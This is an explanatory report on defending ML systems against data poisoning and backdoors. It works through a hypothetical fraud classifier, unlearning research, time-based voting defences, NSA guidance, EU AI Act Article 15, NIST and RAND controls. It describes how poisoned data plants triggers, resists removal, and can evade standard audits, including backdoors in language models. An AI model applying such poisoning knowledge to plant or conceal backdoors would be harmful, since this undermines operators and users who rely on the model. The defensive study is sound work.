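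The simplest method was to continue training on the remaining clean data, as the marketplace would if it deleted the attacker's listings and carried on. This worked fairly well against poison meant to lower overall accuracy. When 2.5 percent of the images were poisoned, it raised accuracy from 69.6 to 86.7 percent, compared with 89.2 percent for a model retrained without the poison. But it typically failed against poison aimed at particular images, even though the model's overall accuracy looked good. Another method, which retrains only the last layers from scratch, lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 43.3 percent.

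The researchers also designed a test for traces of deleted data. They added random noise to some training examples, kept a record of the noise, and later calculated

*I* = (*g* · *ξ*) / (*ε* ‖*g*‖)

for each example. Here *ξ* is the noise, *ε* is its typical size, and *g* describes how the model's error changes when the original example changes slightly. If the model has kept nothing of the noise, *I* averages zero. All eight methods left some trace by this measure, although most had done well on a standard audit that checks whether a model still recognises its training examples. An operator relying on the standard audit could wrongly conclude that the poison was gone.

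Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more computation than the methods were allowed. They also move the weights in a direction that clean data barely affects, so clean data alone cannot move the weights back.

Results with simpler poison are more encouraging. One of the eight methods, SSD, weakens the weights most tied to the unwanted examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that SSD removed a simple backdoor even when the researchers had identified only 10 percent of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster developed an improved version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent. These findings don't contradict the failures, because Pawelczyk and colleagues deliberately used stronger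 attacks. But an operator that doesn't know what kind of poison it has cannot tell whether SSD will work.

Work from 2025 takes a different approach and uses the history of training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PDLRecover*, studied groups of devices that train a shared model together. Their method goes back over the stored updates from the honest devices and estimates what each would have been without the attackers:

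new update ≈ old update + *H* × (new weights − old weights),

where *H* approximates how the update changes as the weights change. Because the estimates drift, the devices periodically calculate exact updates, and they do so again at the end. Li and colleagues report a model comparable to a retrained one for much less computation. Earlier versions of this idea required a central server to store every participant's updates, which can reveal private data. *PDLRecover* splits the stored history into encoded shares so that no single participant can read it. An operator can use such a method only if it saved the updates during training.

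*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far a given amount of altered, added or removed data could move a model's weights. If the model gives the same answer for all weights in that range, this proves that such an attack could not have changed the answer. The calculation overestimates the range, so it may fail to clear a safe model. The operator also has to assume a maximum amount of poison.

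None of this work overturns the finding of Pawelczyk and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final version in January 2026. For a classifier that the marketplace can retrain in a few hours, restoring a clean version is more reliable than trying to repair the weights from night 55.

### Voting among models of different ages

Many defences assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples. That assumption is weak when an attacker can cheaply open more accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proposed limits based on time instead, because an attacker can add more examples today but cannot add them to last month's data. They use two measures:

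earliness = current night − first poisoned night + 1,

duration = last poisoned night − first poisoned night + 1.

On night 55, the attack on the marketplace has an earliness of 16. Its duration is also 16 if the attacker is still posting, but only 5 if the attacker stopped after night 44.

Their defence trains a separate model for each period and lets the most recent ones vote. Suppose the marketplace trains one model on each night's data and uses the latest 24. A five-night attack can poison at most five of them. If 18 of the models would otherwise vote "fraud" and 6 "honest", the worst result is 13 to 11, and the listing is still classified as fraud. The full 16-night attack can poison 16 models and change the result even if all 24 would otherwise agree. To withstand 16 poisoned nights, the company would need at least 33 models and nearly unanimous votes.

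Each model must start from the same fixed base. If it started from the previous night's weights, as the marketplace's classifier does, one poisoned night would affect every later model. Training each model on several nights of data also weakens the protection. If each model uses three nights of data, a five-night attack can affect seven models.

Wang and Feizi tested the idea on 191,939 news headlines from 71 months, with models that sorted them into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54 percent of the time. A vote among 24 monthly models was nearly as accurate, and for a sizeable share of headlines, no attack that began within the previous 8 to 11 months could have changed the answer, nor could any attack that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. This guarantee follows from counting the votes, so no attacks had to be simulated.

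The defence depends on accurate dates. An outsider can choose when to submit data but usually cannot backdate it, though an intruder who can edit the database might be able to. A patient attacker can also outlast the voting period. Even so, the defence could give the company more time to discover an attack before it takes effect.

### What the company loses by going back

Night 39's version was not trained on data from the following 16 nights, so it may miss scams that appeared since then. The news headlines suggest that this loss can be uneven. When Wang and Feizi trained on the latest 12 months instead of only the latest month, accuracy on world news fell from 59.0 to 25.6 percent, while accuracy on travel rose from 52.3 to 62.3 percent. The result shows that old data can hurt accuracy on a fast-changing subject and improve it on a slow one, although they did not test a restored model.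 The marketplace should therefore test night 39's version separately on each type of fraud.

Suppose that version misses 40 more fraudulent listings a day than night 55's, and retraining takes three days. Going back would let through 120 extra frauds, while keeping the poisoned version would let through 30 if the attacker continued to use the backdoor ten times a day. The second figure could be far too low, because the attacker can post many more listings as soon as the company starts to investigate, and the company can't be sure that the phrase it found is the only trigger.

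It could instead run both versions for those three days and hide any listing that either one flags. The newer version would catch recent scams, and the version from night 39 would catch familiar kinds of fraud that use the odd phrase. A recent scam with the phrase could still get past both, so reviewers would have to check every listing that contains it. Running both would also hide more listings from honest sellers by mistake, and it would be a poor choice if the poison had taught the classifier to block an honest competitor.

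Rolling back can also undo repairs. If the company fixed a flaw in its listing form on night 50, restoring all the software from night 39 would bring the flaw back. Engineers need to reapply such fixes and check that they work with the older model. The night 39 weights may also have been trained on personal data that people have since asked the company to delete. In that case, the company might have to start from a still older version, and it would need a record of the deletion requests so that it could leave the data out when it retrains.

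## Official guidance and law: what operators are asked to do

A company can recover from poisoning only if it kept the right copies and records beforehand. Government agencies have published advice on what to keep, and their main guidance on training data is the information sheet *AI Data Security*, which the NSA and its partners released in May 2025. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to follow the sheet, but following it is voluntary.

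### The ten steps

The sheet lists ten steps, which fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Steps |
|---|---|
| Knowing where data came from and whether it has changed | Track provenance, check hashes, sign revisions |
| Limiting who and what can reach it | Use trusted infrastructure, classify data and control access |
| Keeping it confidential | Encrypt it, use certified storage, apply privacy techniques, erase old drives |
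| Keeping the other measures up to date | Repeat risk assessments |

After the ten steps, which do not include screening, the sheet advises operators to sanitise data before every training run. The agencies concede that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data.

Three of the sheet's recommendations ask a lot of an operator. One is to record every change to the data in a signed, append-only ledger, which accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. A common way to build one is to store the previous entry's hash in each new entry. The marketplace's ledger might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

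| Entry | Change | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A buyer reports listing 812 as fraudulent | none | 6a1c |
| 2 | A reviewer changes the label to honest | 6a1c | d27f |
| 3 | A script removes a duplicate of listing 640 | d27f | 90be |

If an intruder rewrites entry 1, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 2. To hide the change, the intruder would have to rewrite every later entry as well. An administrator who controls the whole ledger could do that, so the company should regularly give the newest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor.

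The agencies accept that operators sometimes need to delete old material, which conflicts with an append-only record. The marketplace could keep only hashes in the ledger and store the listings elsewhere. It could then delete a listing and add an entry recording the deletion.

The sheet also recommends that the original data be signed, and that each revision be signed by the person responsible for it. This would put an employee's name on every label they changed. But programs make most of the changes in a pipeline, and buyers have no signing keys. The marketplace's collection program could sign each report as it arrives, which would prove when it came and from which account.

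NIST (2026) deals with programs more directly in a discussion draft that adapts its general catalogue of security controls to AI. The draft suggests giving each training pipeline a unique identity and access only to specific datasets and model files. A signature from the nightly training job would then identify that job alone.

The third demanding recommendation is to abort training and audit the whole database if its certificate fails the check. A certificate normally shows who owns a signing key, so the company must also check the signatures on the data itself. An expired certificate would fail too. For the marketplace, a cancelled run means using the previous night's classifier for another day, which is usually a small loss. Auditing the whole database takes much longer, and after several false alarms staff may be tempted to skip the check. The company should therefore renew certificates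 well before they expire.

### Telling drift from an attack

As a rule of thumb, the agencies say that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. But drift can also be abrupt. In one of their examples, a data supplier switches from miles to kilometres, which would multiply every distance by 1.6 at once.

The rule also does not account for how rare attacks may be. Suppose the marketplace sees 20 abrupt changes a year from harmless causes, such as holiday sales and redesigned forms, and one from an attack. Then only about 5 percent of abrupt changes are attacks. The company should still investigate each one but expect most to be harmless.

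Suppose an attacker's poisoned data lowers the classifier's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points a night, and an alarm goes off if accuracy drops by one point from one night to the next. After 30 nights the classifier has lost three points without setting off the alarm. Comparing each new version with one from a month earlier would reveal the loss, though not its cause.

To look for the cause, the company can run both versions on the same recent listings, after staff have verified the labels. The accuracy figures here are invented:

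| What happened | Version from 30 nights ago | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 95% | 95% |
| Drift | 90% | 94% |
| Poisoning that lowers accuracy | 95% | 91% |
| Backdoor | 95% | 95% |

If the old version does worse than it used to, the listings must have changed, because its weights have not. Retraining on newer data should then help. If the latest version does worse than the old one, retraining probably caused the harm, although a faulty preparation script could produce the same result. This comparison assumes that the old version is clean.

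A backdoor leaves the figures the same as on an ordinary night, so the company also has to check the incoming data. The sheet recommends comparing the statistical make-up of new data with that of the training data, and keeping records detailed enough to identify which items are causing a shift. A new phrase used by thousands of unrelated sellers is probably a trend, but one that comes from 12 accounts opened in the same week deserves a closer look.

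### Outnumbering the poison

The agencies also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. They suggest this only when few examples are poisoned, and note that it cannot repair a model after training. In the later experiments on language models, however, clean data often failed to dilute a backdoor and sometimes strengthened it.

The sheet suggests making slightly altered copies of existing examples as one way to get more data. This can backfire if the operator has not found the poisoned examples. If the marketplace makes four copies of every listing, 60 poisoned listings become 300 and their share stays the same. Copying helps only if the alterations happen to damage the trigger or the company copies only listings it has verified.

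The sheet also recommends combining several models, which helps only if they learn from different data, as in Wang and Feizi's voting scheme.

### Restoring an earlier model

The ten steps do not include keeping earlier versions of a model or restoring one. The same agencies and Canada's had covered this a year earlier in NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which recommends that operators prepare for automated rollbacks so that they can return to the "last known good state" if an update causes problems or an attacker compromises the system.

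Under the 2024 guidance, operators should also store a hash and an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof place, and keep the hashes or decryption keys in a separate vault. They should put code, models, settings, data and tests under version control, and use backups that nobody can alter, especially for logs. Access to the weights should require two people acting together. Before deploying a different version, operators should fully test its accuracy, performance and security.

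These measures would have given the marketplace a copy of night 39's classifier, but the guidance does not cover how to find the last good version or how long to keep old ones. An automated rollback from night 55 to night 54 would restore another poisoned model. Under the guidance, a person should oversee releases as a failsafe, and they would need the data records described in the 2025 sheet to choose the right version.

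It also recommends that operators irretrievably delete some components, such as training models and cryptographic keys, when a process that exposed them ends. This limits what a thief can find. But applying the advice too broadly could interfere with rollback, because a company might delete its only clean model or the key to the encrypted copy. Operators should decide in advance which versions and keys the deletion program must keep.

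The 2024 guidance is mainly for organisations that run models that someone else developed, so it has little on nightly retraining. The 2025 sheet builds on it, and an operator that retrains its own model needs both.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, makes some protection against poisoning compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* sets these requirements:

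- The system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life.
- Its instructions for use must state its accuracy and the measures used.
- It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Backup plans are one way to achieve this, but the article does not require them.
- If it keeps learning in service, its developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs distort its future inputs, or reduce that risk as far as possible.
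- It must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

For the last of these, the article requires measures "where appropriate" to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning here means tampering with ready-made components used in training, such as a supplier's model. The article does not prescribe hashes, signatures or rollback, but a company that could neither repair nor replace a poisoned model would struggle to argue that it could "resolve" an attack.

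The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an outside intruder better than an employee, such as whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025. The wording on data poisoning is not limited to third parties, so it may cover a dishonest insider who alters training data.

The article also covers accidental faults and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine learning researchers study both as robustness. A company that cannot tell drift from poisoning has to prepare for both.

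The European Commission's *AI Act* classes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan as high-risk. The category also covers remote biometric identification and safety components in transport and surgery. The marketplace's fraud classifier would probably fall outside it, but a model the company used to sort job applicants would be covered. The main duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and a company that only uses the system has fewer.

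As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone. In July, the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

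Systems in service before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring model that goes into service in November 2027 and is retrained weekly on new data, with the same design, could arguably stay exempt for years even though its weights keep changing.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others are published, companies have little official detail on what counts as "appropriate" protection against poisoning.

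### What NIST and RAND ask for in addition

NIST's draft includes the data pipeline in a system's baseline configuration, the approved set-up against which an operator checks later changes. Under the draft, operators should also analyse the effects of small changes in advance, such as raising the marketplace's fraud threshold, because a minor setting can greatly alter a model's behaviour. Organisations should not deploy a model that misses their own quality targets. A company could set those targets too low, but if it writes them down before testing, it cannot quietly lower them to let a bad model through.

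One of the draft's two examples is hiring software that updates after interviews and hires. Its feedback is lopsided because the company never learns how well rejected applicants would have done. This resembles the feedback problem in Article 15.

NIST had planned to release a fuller draft by mid-2026 and finish in 2027. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the January outline as the latest document. The project's new name follows an executive order requiring US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

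*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, by the US research organisation RAND, ranks controls by how much risk each could remove, which helps a company that cannot afford all of them. The ranking adds up the weighted threats that each control addresses, so it is an estimate, not a measurement of attacks prevented. RAND advises companies to adjust it to their own circumstances.

RAND asks operators of live systems to review and document every change to training data, code and settings. The marketplace receives too many reports for a person to read, at 10,000 a night, but it could review the rules for accepting them and a sample of each batch. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* adds clear ways for people to report harmful outputs, and rewards for those who find ways around a model's safeguards. A reporting channel can reveal what screening has missed, as when a buyer's complaint exposed the backdoor in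 the marketplace example.

### What an outsider could verify

Much of this advice concerns internal systems that customers never see. An outsider could still test several of the measures, most of them with the company's cooperation:

| Measure | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stating accuracy in the instructions | A customer tests the system on their own labelled examples | Backdoors and rare errors |
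| Keeping an append-only ledger | An auditor looks for a hash saved months ago in the current ledger | Whether the entries were true when written |
| Aborting training after a failed check | An auditor alters a test copy of the database and starts a run | Whether staff bypass the check at other times |
| Preparing for rollback | An auditor picks an old version and times its return to service | Whether that version is clean |
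| Screening data | An auditor plants marked examples in a test copy and counts how many the screen removes | Poison of a different kind |

Only the first check needs no help from the company. For the others, an auditor needs access to the pipeline, and voluntary guidance gives no one a right to it. For companies that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, however, the July amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union provides for information requests and inspections, with penalty payments for those that refuse.

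Inspectors can confirm that a company has a process for screening data and a rollback plan, and that both work in a test, but even with full access they could not rule out poisoned data in a training set. Whether the screening and rollback plan are "appropriate" to the risk is a matter of judgement.

Customers can ask for evidence in their contracts. The NSA sheet advises them to consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify formally that their products are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that had never searched its data could truthfully sign such a certificate, so the customer should also ask how the supplier filtered the data and what its tests found. The sheet says suppliers should ideally be able to show both.
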